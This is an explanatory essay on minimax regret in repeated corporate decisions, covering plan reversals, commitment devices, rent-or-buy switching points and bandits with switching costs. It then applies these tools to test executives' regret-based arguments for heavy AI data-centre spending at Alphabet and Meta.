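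Finally, the managers can vary the payoffs that set the largest regrets to see how much change would alter the choice. If Turn's payoff when the new technology wins is above 105 instead of 100, the choice moves from Hedge to Turn. If Stay's payoff when the old technology holds is below 55 instead of 60, the choice also moves to Turn, and if it is above 98, to Stay. Few companies can forecast five years of earnings to within 5%, so the original table does not give the managers a firm reason to prefer Hedge to Turn.

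## Asking again each year and setting a point to change course

Most companies review their direction every year, if only because they have to set a budget. This lets managers act on new information, but it also lets them put off a costly change. A company that applies minimax regret afresh at each review can keep putting off the same change even if it learns nothing between reviews.

### How a regret rule can cause delay

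In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) give the example of a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy, and studying affects her score only if the exam is hard. Using minimax regret, she plays today and plans to study tomorrow. The next day she applies the rule to her two remaining options and plays again.

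The invented company can do the same. Suppose it still uses the old technology, and its managers are considering a change that may turn out to be unnecessary. They expect no useful news during the next year. The payoffs below are new, again in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Payoff if change proves unnecessary | Payoff if change proves necessary | Largest regret today | Largest regret a year later, "change now" dropped | Largest regret a year later, "change now" kept |
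|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change now | 0 | 22 | 18 | – | – |
| Wait a year, then change | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Never change | 18 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Changing now earns 22 if the change proves necessary, because the company gets ahead of its competitors. Waiting a year earns 10 either way, since the company profits from the old technology for another year but loses its lead. Waiting has the lowest maximum regret, 12, so the managers plan to wait a year and then change.

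A year later, the managers have missed the chance to change early, so they drop that option. The best payoffs are now 18 and 10. Changing has a regret of 8 if it proves unnecessary, while never changing has a regret of only 4 if change proves necessary. The managers therefore cancel the change and end up with the plan they rejected a year earlier, although their estimates are the same.

The company's own delay removed the 22 from the table. That cut the largest regret of never changing from 16 to 4, so doing nothing looked much safer.

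The managers can also keep delaying the change without ever cancelling it. If they move the five-year horizon forward at each review, and the new estimates look like the old ones, they will see the first table again every January and decide each time to change next year.

A company that chose by expected payoff would avoid both problems. Let q be the probability that the change proves necessary. Waiting has a lower expected payoff than changing now when q is above 0.45, and a lower one than never changing when q is below 0.67, so it is never the best choice. The company would change now if q were above 0.53 and otherwise never change, and a year without news would not alter its choice.

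### Keeping the lost chance in the comparison

Halpern and Leung suggest measuring regret against the original menu, including directions the company can no longer take. The managers still choose only between changing and not changing, but they compare both with the 22 they could once have earned. The largest regret is then 12 for changing and 16 for not changing, so the company carries out its plan.

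This always works if the company learns nothing new. If the menu and the company's beliefs don't change, each plan's regret stays the same from year to year, so the plan with the smallest regret on the full list also has the smallest regret on any shorter list that contains it.

News can cause a reversal even if the options stay the same. Suppose the company has a year before it must choose between Stay and Turn, with the original regrets of 70 for Stay if the new technology wins and 40 for Turn if the old one holds. Two forecasters agree that the new technology has a 0.4 chance of winning, and that its sales next year are equally likely to be weak or strong. But the first would put the chance of winning at 0.05 after a weak year and 0.75 after a strong one. The second thinks strong early sales partly come from buyers rushing to use a subsidy, and would put it at 0.45 after a weak year and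 0.35 after a strong one.

At the start, planning to turn whatever happens has an expected regret of 24 on both forecasts. Planning to stay after a weak year and turn after a strong one has an expected regret of 6.75 on the first forecast and 28.75 on the second. Under minimax expected regret, the company plans to turn in any case, because 24 is less than 28.75. After a year of weak sales, the largest expected regret is 40 × 0.95 = 38 for turning and 70 × 0.45 = 31.5 for staying, so the company stays, contrary to its plan.

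To prevent this, the managers' beliefs must meet a condition called *rectangularity*, which the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced for a different rule. The managers must include every combination of one forecaster's view after a weak year with another's view after a strong year. In the example this adds two combined forecasts, which today put the new technology's chance at 0.2 and 0.6. With all four forecasts on the list, the company plans from the start to stay after a weak year and turn after a strong one, and it still wants to do so when the news arrives. But the forecasters, who agreed that the chance was 0.4, now have to accept a plan made for any chance from 0.2 to 0.6.

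### Whether forgone choices should matter

Many theorists think it irrational to care about directions the company can no longer take. Economists call this view *consequentialism*, and Mark Machina described it as snipping a decision tree at the present moment and throwing away everything except the branches still open. At the second review, changing earns 10 and never changing earns 18 or 6. The company could have earned 22 by acting a year ago, but that does not change these figures.

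Andy Grove's question at Intel, about what a new chief executive would do, also ignores the past, so it protects a company from managers who defend an old choice. A fixed menu of options guards against a different problem, in which managers delay a plan and then drop it because the delay has made dropping it seem like a small loss.

In *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, Hayashi (2008) works out what follows if the chooser ignores the past. In his example, an investor must decide when to sell a share. Its price rises by 5 or falls by 7 in the first period. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose before, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell. By minimax regret, the investor should sell the share if it falls in the first period and otherwise keep holding it. The largest possible regret under this plan is 11.

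Suppose the price does fall. Looking only at the choices left, the investor would have a regret of 11 from selling if the price recovers and 9 from holding if it falls again, and so keeps the share. If the investor still counted the earlier chance to sell at no loss, the largest regret would be 16 for holding and 11 for selling, and the investor would sell as planned. A manager who promised to close a project after a bad first year could also talk themselves out of it by looking only at the choices left.

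Hayashi identifies two causes of such reversals, new information and lost opportunities. He proves that if someone ignores past opportunities and never wants to depart from a plan, their choice between two options cannot depend on which other options are available. Among the regret rules he studies, only maximising expected payoff meets this condition after the first period. A board that agrees with the consequentialists therefore has a good reason to stop using minimax regret at its reviews, since otherwise it must accept that it will break some of its plans.

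Halpern and Leung illustrate the same difficulty with two decisions that look identical after the first step. In both, the first remaining direction pays 1 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second pays 2.1 and 1. If the chooser has already given up a direction paying 3 and 0, the original plan was to take the second. If the forgone direction paid 0 and 3, the plan was to take the first. Someone who looks only at the remaining payoffs must choose the same direction both times, and so breaks the plan in one of the decisions.

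Hayashi proposes instead that choosers predict their own later behaviour and plan around it. The managers would foresee that they would cancel the change next year, so they could not carry out a plan to wait and then change. That leaves changing now, with a largest regret of 18, or never changing, with a largest regret of 16, so they would decide at the start never to change. If they could bind themselves to change after a year, their largest regret would be 12.

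Regret over past choices also affects reviews. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) presents a model in which people who made a poor first choice may stick with it because switching would show them what they had missed. They may also try to make up for it by choosing something close to what they turned down. The tendency to stick is stronger when the second decision involves little money, and the tendency to compensate grows as the stakes rise. If this holds for managers, those who chose the old technology might resist a small pilot of the new one, which would tell them a lot and earn them little, and later overcommit to a full move.

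### Three ways to hold a company to its plan

A written plan is the simplest option. While all the directions are still open, the managers record what they will do at the next review after good news, bad news or no news. If nothing on the list has happened by then, they carry out the plan without recalculating. If the forecasters disagree about what weak sales would mean, the plan should settle the question before the sales figures arrive, because that disagreement caused the reversal from Turn to Stay.

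The managers can also keep a fixed comparison set by leaving the old rows in the regret table with their original payoffs. They should still add new directions and delete any that turn out never to have been possible. Halpern and Leung suggest giving forgone directions a lower weight, perhaps one that falls over time. In the example, the company carries out the change if it gives regrets measured against the lost early change a weight above one half.

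Binding the decision in advance is stronger than either. The managers could order equipment now for delivery in a year, with a fee for cancelling. If the fee is 3, never changing will earn 15 or 3 at the second review. The regret of changing is then at most 5 and that of cancelling at most 7, so the company changes even if it ignores the forgone direction. Any fee above 2 has the same effect. If clear news arrives that the change is unnecessary, the company can still cancel and earn 15 after the fee instead of 10, which it could not do under a contract with no right to cancel.

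### Setting a switching point

The written plan should also include the point at which the company will abandon a direction that is losing money. Managers often don't know how long the losses will last, because a competitor may stumble or a government may change its policy. Their problem has the same structure as a well-studied puzzle in which a skier can rent skis each day or buy them once, without knowing how long the season will last. Staying in the wrong direction corresponds to renting, and reversing corresponds to buying.

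As before, staying with the old technology while the new one wins costs the company 14 a year. Suppose reversing costs 28 in total, with 14 in cash and 14 lost during the year the change takes. The rule is to switch when the accumulated loss equals the cost of reversal, which here is after 28/14 = 2 years.

If the losses stop before two years have passed, the company never switches and pays what it would have paid with hindsight. If they continue, it pays 28 in losses and 28 to reverse, for a total of 56. With hindsight it would have reversed at once and paid 28. The company therefore never pays more than twice what it would have paid with hindsight.

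No other fixed date gives a better guarantee. The worst case for any date is that the losses would have stopped just after the switch. If the company switches after x years, it has paid 14x + 28, while the best choice in hindsight would have cost the smaller of 14x and 28.

| Switch after | Company pays | Hindsight would have paid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 years | 56 | 28 | 2 |
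| 4 years | 84 | 28 | 3 |

Minimax regret is less precise here than the ratio, which gives a single date of two years. The largest gap between what the company pays and the hindsight cost is 28 for every date from today up to two years and grows after that, so minimax regret sets only a latest date.

The managers should add up the actual losses rather than count years. If the yearly losses were 5, 10 and 15, they would reach 28 only near the end of the third year. The managers should also count only the losses that a change would end. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) studies this situation, in which a one-time payment lowers the running cost without removing it. If reversing would cut the company's yearly loss from 14 to 7, it would save 7 a year, and the switching point would move to four years. By then the company would have lost 56 and would pay another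 28 to reverse, for a total of 84. The hindsight cost would be 56, so the ratio would be only 1.5.

Writing down the figure before there are any losses to defend makes escalation of commitment harder. However, the rule does not use what the company knows. If managers are confident the losses will last more than two years, they should reverse now, and if they are confident the losses will stop within two years, they should not reverse at all. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for news.

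### Choosing the switching date at random

A company that picks its switching date at random can lower the ratio, on average, to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, where e is about 2.718. Cui and Dinitz credit both this result and the factor of two to Anna Karlin and her colleagues. Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) give the distribution of dates in *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*. If time is measured in units of the break-even period, here two years, the chance of having switched by time t is (e^t − 1)/(e − 1), for t between 0 and 1.

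Suppose the losses stop at some time s, no later than 1. If the company has already switched at time x, it has paid x + 1. If it has not switched, it has paid s. The average payment is:

[integral from 0 to s of (1 + x)e^x dx + s(e − e^s)] / (e − 1)

The integral equals s × e^s, so the total is s × e/(e − 1). With hindsight the company would have paid s, so the ratio is e/(e − 1) no matter when the losses stop within the break-even period. If they last longer, the company pays e/(e − 1) on average and would have paid 1 with hindsight, so the ratio is the same.

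For the invented company, this means a 38% chance of switching in the first year and a 62% chance of switching in the second. If the losses last, it pays 44 on average instead of 56. But if they would have stopped after one year, there is a 38% chance that it has already paid more than 28 to escape a loss of 14. Dinitz, Im and colleagues point out this risk of paying more than twice the hindsight cost in *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023). The two-year rule never exceeds that limit. A company that expects to face the choice only once has little reason to accept the risk for a better average.

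Forecasts are more useful to a company than chance. Cardas and colleagues describe a rule that uses an unreliable forecast and limits the cost to 1.5 times the hindsight cost if the forecast is right and three times if it is wrong. The invented company can stay within these limits by switching after one year if the losses are forecast to last more than two years, and after four years otherwise. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) extends the idea to forecasts that give a probability for each possible duration. In experiments, its method did particularly well when the forecast had two peaks, as it can in a technology contest where the losses will either end soon or last for many years.

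Cardas and colleagues also found that a signal can help through its timing alone. They assume that it is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start and the end of the losses. An early signal then makes a short run more plausible, and a long silence suggests that the losses will last. The best possible ratio falls to about 1.48 for a fixed rule and 1.44 for a randomised one. One simple rule achieves 1.49. Under this rule, the company would never switch if the signal came in the first three months, would switch after two years if it came between then and the ninth month, and would switch in the ninth month if there had been no signal. Few companies know of a signal that follows this pattern, but the result supports treating the absence of expected good news as a reason to reverse sooner.

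### Regret over many repeated choices

The rent-or-buy rule covers a single reversal. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan studied people who make the same kind of choice repeatedly. Regret here means the total loss from all the choices minus the total loss from the single direction that would have done best if kept throughout. Gilliland, in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, reports that the average regret of Hannan's procedures shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of choices, so their total regret grows only in proportion to √T.

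Some of this regret is unavoidable. Suppose there are two directions, and a separate coin toss decides whether each one loses 0 or 1 each time. Over 100 choices, any rule for choosing between them loses 50 on average, while the luckier direction loses only about 47. Over 10,000 choices, the gap is about 28, because it grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of choices.

Rules that keep regret this low have to choose partly at random, according to the paper *Conditional universal consistency*. If a rule for choosing between two directions were fully predictable, an opponent could always make the chosen direction lose 1 and the other lose 0. After 100 choices the chooser would have lost 100, while keeping to one of the two directions throughout would have lost at most 50.

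### Why switching costs slow learning

Suppose that each change of direction costs as much as the largest possible loss from a single choice. If the company sees how every direction performed each time, its unavoidable regret over T choices still grows with T^(1/2). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that if the company sees only the result of the direction it chose, the regret grows with T^(2/3), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. For 1,000 choices, T^(1/2) is about 32 and T^(2/3) is 100.

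*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains that the chooser can find out which direction is better only by switching between them. Dekel and colleagues make this hard by having the losses of all directions rise and fall together, much as profits do in a recession, while one direction is always better by a small amount g. A company that stays put sees its losses change but cannot tell whether its direction or the whole market is the cause. When it switches, it can look for a sudden jump in its losses.

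Finding the better direction takes roughly 1/g² switches. If the company does not find it, it loses about g × T. The worst gap for the company is the one that makes these two costs equal:

1/g² = g × T, so g = T^(−1/3), and both costs are T^(2/3)

A simple method comes close to this limit. The company divides the T choices into blocks of length B and keeps the same direction throughout each block. It then has T/B blocks, each with a loss between 0 and B. Applying one of the √T rules to the blocks gives a regret of about B × √(T/B) = √(TB). The company also switches at most T/B times, so its total regret, leaving out constant multipliers, is about:

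√(TB) + T/B

A longer block raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal, at T^(2/3) each, when B = T^(1/3). With 1,000 choices, the company would keep each direction for 10 choices and have a regret of about 100 + 100 = 200. If a switch costs c instead of 1, the best block length becomes c^(2/3) × T^(1/3) and the regret grows with c^(1/3). Making a switch eight times as costly makes the best block four times as long and doubles the regret.

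In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026), Gan showed that the exact rate for a fixed number of directions is T^(2/3) / (log T)^(2/3), so plain blocks are slightly wasteful. Gan's method improves on them by switching at random moments within each block and giving more weight to results just before and after a switch, when market conditions have had the least time to change.

### What this means for a company with few choices

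These results are almost no help in estimating how much regret a company will have if it chooses its main technology a few times in a generation. With eight or fewer choices, the estimate for the block method, 2 × T^(2/3), is at least T, which is the most the company could lose by choosing badly every time. For two directions and six choices, the lower limit on regret proved by Dekel and colleagues is only 0.016, less than a fiftieth of the cost of one switch. The results also assume that the company's choices do not affect later losses, which is doubtful for a large company.

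The reasoning behind the results is more useful to a company than the rates, particularly the role of what it can see. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) shows that regret can be kept near T^(1/2) if and only if, for every pair of directions, following at least one of them reveals the results of both. A single direction that reveals everything is neither necessary nor sufficient. If two directions show only their own results and a third shows the results of all three, regret still grows with T^(2/3), because the company must pay to move to the third direction whenever it wants to compare the other two.

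In the simplest case, one direction reveals the results of both and the other reveals nothing. The chooser stays with the direction that reveals nothing but starts trials of the other at random moments, continuing each trial for as long as the revealing direction has done better since the trial began. Each trial involves at most two switches and adds at most one unit of loss. A company that relies on a supplier's technology and can't see how its own version would perform could run short trials of that version in the same way, fixing the rule for ending each one beforehand.

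Competitors' published results are a cheaper source of information. A company that can see how its rivals are doing with the new technology is closer to the case where switching costs do not change how fast regret grows. Even then, choosing afresh at fixed intervals can be wasteful. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) compares choosing independently at the start of each block with "lazy" methods, which tend to keep the current choice. When the chooser can see the results of every option, the proven upper limit on regret over T periods grows with T^(2/3) for independent choices and with T^(1/2) for the lazy method.

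A company with many similar product lines faces more choices than one that has to move all at once. If it reviews ten lines every quarter, it makes 200 choices in five years. As long as some lines use each technology, it also sees both technologies' results under the same market conditions, without switching any line just to compare them.

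## Testing a real argument from regret: spending on AI data centres

Large technology companies are spending heavily on data centres to train and run AI models. Some of their chief executives defend the spending with an argument from regret, saying that building too little would be a far worse mistake than building too much. The steps used for the invented company can also test this argument.

### What the executives have said

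In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as NBC DFW reported. The same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but that a company that fell behind would be out of position in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

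Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. His example was a company that built as if superintelligence were five years away when it was possible in three.

By October 2026 Zuckerberg was more candid about how little Meta had known. He recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" before seeing the models it would pay for (*Muse Wonder*, podcast transcript, Cheeky Pint, 2026). He asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang replied that it was not clear at all (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). Susan Li, the chief financial officer, warned that failure would be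 "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

Alphabet and Meta have increased their spending while making this argument. The table below gives figures in billions of dollars. Free cash flow, in the second-to-last row, is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, July to September 2026 | 51.4 | 34.9 |
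| Capital spending planned for 2026 | 195 to 205 | 135 to 145 |
| Free cash flow, July to September 2026 | −9.1 | −2.1 |
| Longer commitments | 924.4 in purchases and 130.5 in leases that have not started | about 420 in debt off the balance sheet, by a Nikkei estimate |

The cash-flow figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet's commitments, which *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) takes from the company's quarterly filing, also cover electricity and video rights, so not all of them are for AI. In February, Alphabet planned to spend only $175 to $185 billion in 2026, according to *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (Nolan, 2026).

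### The argument as a regret table

Suppose a large technology company can build data centres fast, build them slowly or rent capacity from others. Demand for AI may arrive soon, arrive a few years late or never reach the expected scale. The payoffs below are invented and are in billions of dollars over five years. Building fast has a regret of $200 billion if demand falls short, to match Zuckerberg's figure.

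| Direction | Payoff if soon | Payoff if late | Payoff if short | Regret if soon | Regret if late | Regret if short | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 600 | 100 | −250 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Build slowly | 200 | 200 | −90 | 400 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Rent | 300 | 150 | −50 | 300 | 50 | 0 | 300 |

With these numbers, the minimax regret choice is to build fast, which is also what the executives chose. But they have publicly described only some of the nine cells. Zuckerberg's example of a company that builds for the wrong year belongs in the cell for building slowly when demand arrives soon, but he gave no figure for the loss, and comparing two regrets requires at least a rough size for each.

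The cell for building fast when demand falls short is also uncertain. On an October 2025 call with analysts, Zuckerberg described the "very worst case" as having built a couple of years too early, with Meta bearing some loss and depreciation before growing into the capacity (Meta, 2025). This assumes that demand comes late. If demand never reaches the expected scale, Meta could not grow into the capacity. His figure of a couple of hundred billion dollars is about a third of the $600 billion that Meta had promised to spend in the United States through 2028, so he was assuming that most of the money would buy something useful.

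In these public statements the executives did not compare how renting or building slowly would turn out if demand disappoints, which is when caution helps. Yet Meta had such options. On the same call, Li described preparing data centre sites in stages, so that Meta could add capacity quickly when needed, and signing partnerships that gave it "option value". Meta also planned to buy capacity from cloud providers. Preparing land and power connections first and ordering the chips later is a way to invest in stages, and it should have its own row.

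Because renting is an option, the missing numbers could change the choice. Minimax regret would switch to renting if falling short cost the fast builder more than 300 instead of 200, or if renting earned more than 400 when demand arrived soon.

### What probability would justify building fast

Pichai and Zuckerberg both spoke of "risk", which can mean the size of a loss or that size weighted by its probability. If they meant the size alone, they were using something close to minimax regret. If they meant the weighted loss, they were relying on probabilities they did not give.

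In the example, if late demand and a shortfall are equally likely, building fast has the lowest expected regret when demand is at least 29% likely to arrive soon. This threshold falls to 20% if late demand is the only alternative, and rises to 40% if a shortfall is the only alternative. An executive who believes in the technology could reasonably hold any of these views.

The threshold depends heavily on the regret from being behind. If renting had a regret of 100 instead of 300 when demand arrived soon, the company would need a 56% chance of early demand to justify building fast, again with the other states equally likely.

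Early demand is also not enough by itself. Wang doubted whether Meta's models would work, and a company that builds fast can lose customers to a competitor with better models even when demand is high. The 600 in the table should therefore be an average over cases where the company's models turn out good and cases where they turn out bad. If the managers use only the good case, they overstate the regret of every other direction.

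### Whose regret it is

Zuckerberg's fear of being "out of position" is natural for someone whose working life is tied to one company. A fund manager who owns shares in Meta, Alphabet and their suppliers loses less if one falls behind another, but loses on most of them if they all overbuild.

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the largest data centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020 (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026)). A record net 38% thought that companies were overinvesting (Stringham (2026), *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). The survey measures the mood of investors who had held a lot of technology shares, so it is weak evidence about future demand, but it is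 better evidence that many owners would fill in the table differently from the chief executives.

Lenders differ even more, because bondholders get the same interest whether AI succeeds modestly or spectacularly. Nearly all of their possible regret therefore comes from the case where demand falls short. When asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% of the fund managers named these companies' bonds, more than named any other source.

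The public may benefit from overbuilding even if investors lose money. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Jeff Bezos comparing AI with the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s, in which investors as a group lost money but the world gained some life-saving drugs. This gives society less reason to regret overbuilding, but it does not help a board that owes its duty to shareholders.

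### How much the companies could undo

Zuckerberg has said that Meta could use surplus computing power to improve its recommendations and advertising, and that outside companies ask almost every week to buy some. Pichai has called Alphabet's infrastructure widely useful and long-lasting. These are good reasons to expect less regret from surplus computing power than a carmaker would have from an empty battery plant.

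The buildings and power connections will probably keep their value better than the chips, which newer chips will outperform. Meta could also sell spare capacity much more easily if it were the only company with too much. If demand falls short across the industry, its competitors would be selling too, and the price would fall.

Some of Alphabet's obligations get worse in that state. It has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and it would have to honour them if the tenants could not pay. According to Dina, the International Monetary Fund calls a related problem "wrong-way risk", because the investment fails when the promised revenue does. Alphabet can set $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue against its commitments, but some of its customers may be unable to pay if AI disappoints.

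The cost of cancelling matters as much as the total. Alphabet's $924.4 billion would be far less alarming if the company could leave most contracts for a small fee, and the earlier formula for the regret of a reversible mistake uses that fee, not the total. Investors cannot work out the fee from the headline figures, and they cannot see the cost of a mistake in current profits. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter when it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so most of that spending will reduce its profits in later years.

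### What losses a company could survive

Alphabet earned $26.2 billion for its shareholders in the third quarter of 2026, so a $200 billion loss would equal about two years of profit at that rate. Meta's operating income would have been $22.9 billion without a large legal settlement, so the same loss would equal a little over two years of operating income. Both companies could probably survive it, and Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's survival did not depend on AI. But neither is paying for the build-out entirely from its own cash. In the same quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares, and Meta plans a new class of stock.

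Zuckerberg distinguished Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on raising money from investors. Mark Williams, a former bank examiner for the Federal Reserve, expects rising borrowing costs to put more pressure on lower-rated borrowers in AI than on highly rated technology companies (Estrada, 2026, *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs rise*). An argument that suits Alphabet can therefore be dangerous for a company that must borrow to follow it.

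As with the invented company, minimax regret accounts for bankruptcy only if the managers include the full loss in the table. Suppose a smaller company faced the payoffs above, and a loss of 250 would close its other business, worth 300. The regret of building fast when demand falls short would then be 500, and renting would minimise the maximum regret.

Even an estimate that counts the full loss from bankruptcy may be too low, because methods for keeping regret small over many choices assume that the company survives to make all of them. A company that takes a 20% risk of closing with each choice has only a 41% chance of surviving four choices, even if the average payoff is high.

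A board can instead treat survival as a minimum requirement, like the fixed threshold that Mogensen and Thorstad prefer, and apply minimax regret only to the directions that meet it. In the example, renting and building slowly meet it, and their largest regrets are 50 and 100, so the company rents. This does not work if holding back could also ruin the company. A firm that raises money on the promise of leading in AI may lose its investors by slowing down, so it has to compare the chance of ruin under each direction.

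### When rivals are choosing too

The table treats demand as outside the company's control, but whether demand is large enough to fill the data centres also depends on how many the industry builds. Gerut reports forecasts by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies' capital spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The more these companies spend, the more demand they need, so their own choices make a shortfall more likely.

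Regret can still be calculated in a game, where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Each company treats its rivals' possible choices as the states. Suppose there are two companies, and if both build fast, the resulting glut hurts them both. The payoffs below apply to either company.

| Direction | Payoff if rival holds back | Payoff if rival builds fast | Regret if rival holds back | Regret if rival builds fast | Largest regret |
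|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 200 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 80 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Under minimax regret, both companies build fast and each lose 100. If they had both held back, each would have earned 80. A company that expected its rival to follow the rule would do better to hold back, but if both reasoned that way, each would hold back and then wish it had built. Halpern and Pass's repeated version of the rule, in which players drop the choices that fail it and apply it again to those left, does not help here because only building fast survives the first round for either company.

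The case looks more like the executives' argument if a company that holds back while its rival builds loses its place in the market, so that its payoff falls from 0 to −150. Building fast is then better whatever the rival does, so its regret is always zero. Yet when both companies build fast, each loses 100, whereas each would have earned 80 if both had held back. Regret measures only what a company could have gained by changing its own choice, so it can be zero for every company even when the industry as a whole has made an expensive mistake.

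David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, read the spending this way in 2024, describing a "cycle of competitive escalation" in which the large cloud companies could not risk waiting. He calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of AI revenue a year to justify what it had already spent, and the same calculation would give a much larger figure now. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed the position of a player in such a game when he said that he was worried about the world's building plans but not his own company's.

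Rivals also change the best time to invest. *Pre-emption* means investing earlier than would otherwise be sensible to get ahead of a competitor. Suppose the first company to build earns 100 if it waits until year four, 90 in year three, 65 in year two and 40 in year one, and the second company to build earns 40. Each would like to be first in year four. But if one plans to build then, the other can build in year three and earn 90, so the first does better to build in year two. They undercut each other until year one, when being first is worth no more than being second. The leader therefore earns 60 less than it would have earned by building first in year four.

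A company that rents data-centre capacity will regret it less if rivals overbuild, because the surplus should make capacity cheap, and the company can sometimes profit from that. It will regret renting more if rivals build too little, because demand could arrive early and the owners could keep the capacity for themselves.

### Whether the two mistakes are really unequal

Some evidence supports Pichai and Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta had repeatedly built for what it thought was an aggressive assumption about its needs, then found that it wanted still more computing power, much of it for its profitable advertising business. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, and its customers have signed contracts for years ahead. For a company with large profits and other uses for the equipment, the loss from building too early may well be smaller than the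 loss from missing a technology that changes its whole market.

But demand has been strong for as long as they have been making the argument, so the loss in the third column is untested, and so is the loss from falling behind. Meta offers a little evidence on the second, because it did not release its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026. Its revenue grew by 26% in the quarter that had just ended, after growing by 28% in the quarter before. Being behind for a year or two had not yet hurt the main business, although Meta was spending heavily to catch up, and Zuckerberg's fear concerns the next decade or more. The October podcast also has a segment on why AI will not be winner-take-all. If that is right, the loss from coming second is smaller than the argument requires.

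There are already signs that some demand could come late. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's bets on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users, "haven't come to fruition yet" (The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*). By October he was telling investors that the investments were paying off. A board can't easily learn from either remark unless it has already decided what would count as failure. Williams advised finance chiefs to set explicit measures of success or failure for AI spending. Pichai and Zuckerberg have explained why they would regret stopping, but neither man named a level of demand at which he would stop in any of these statements.
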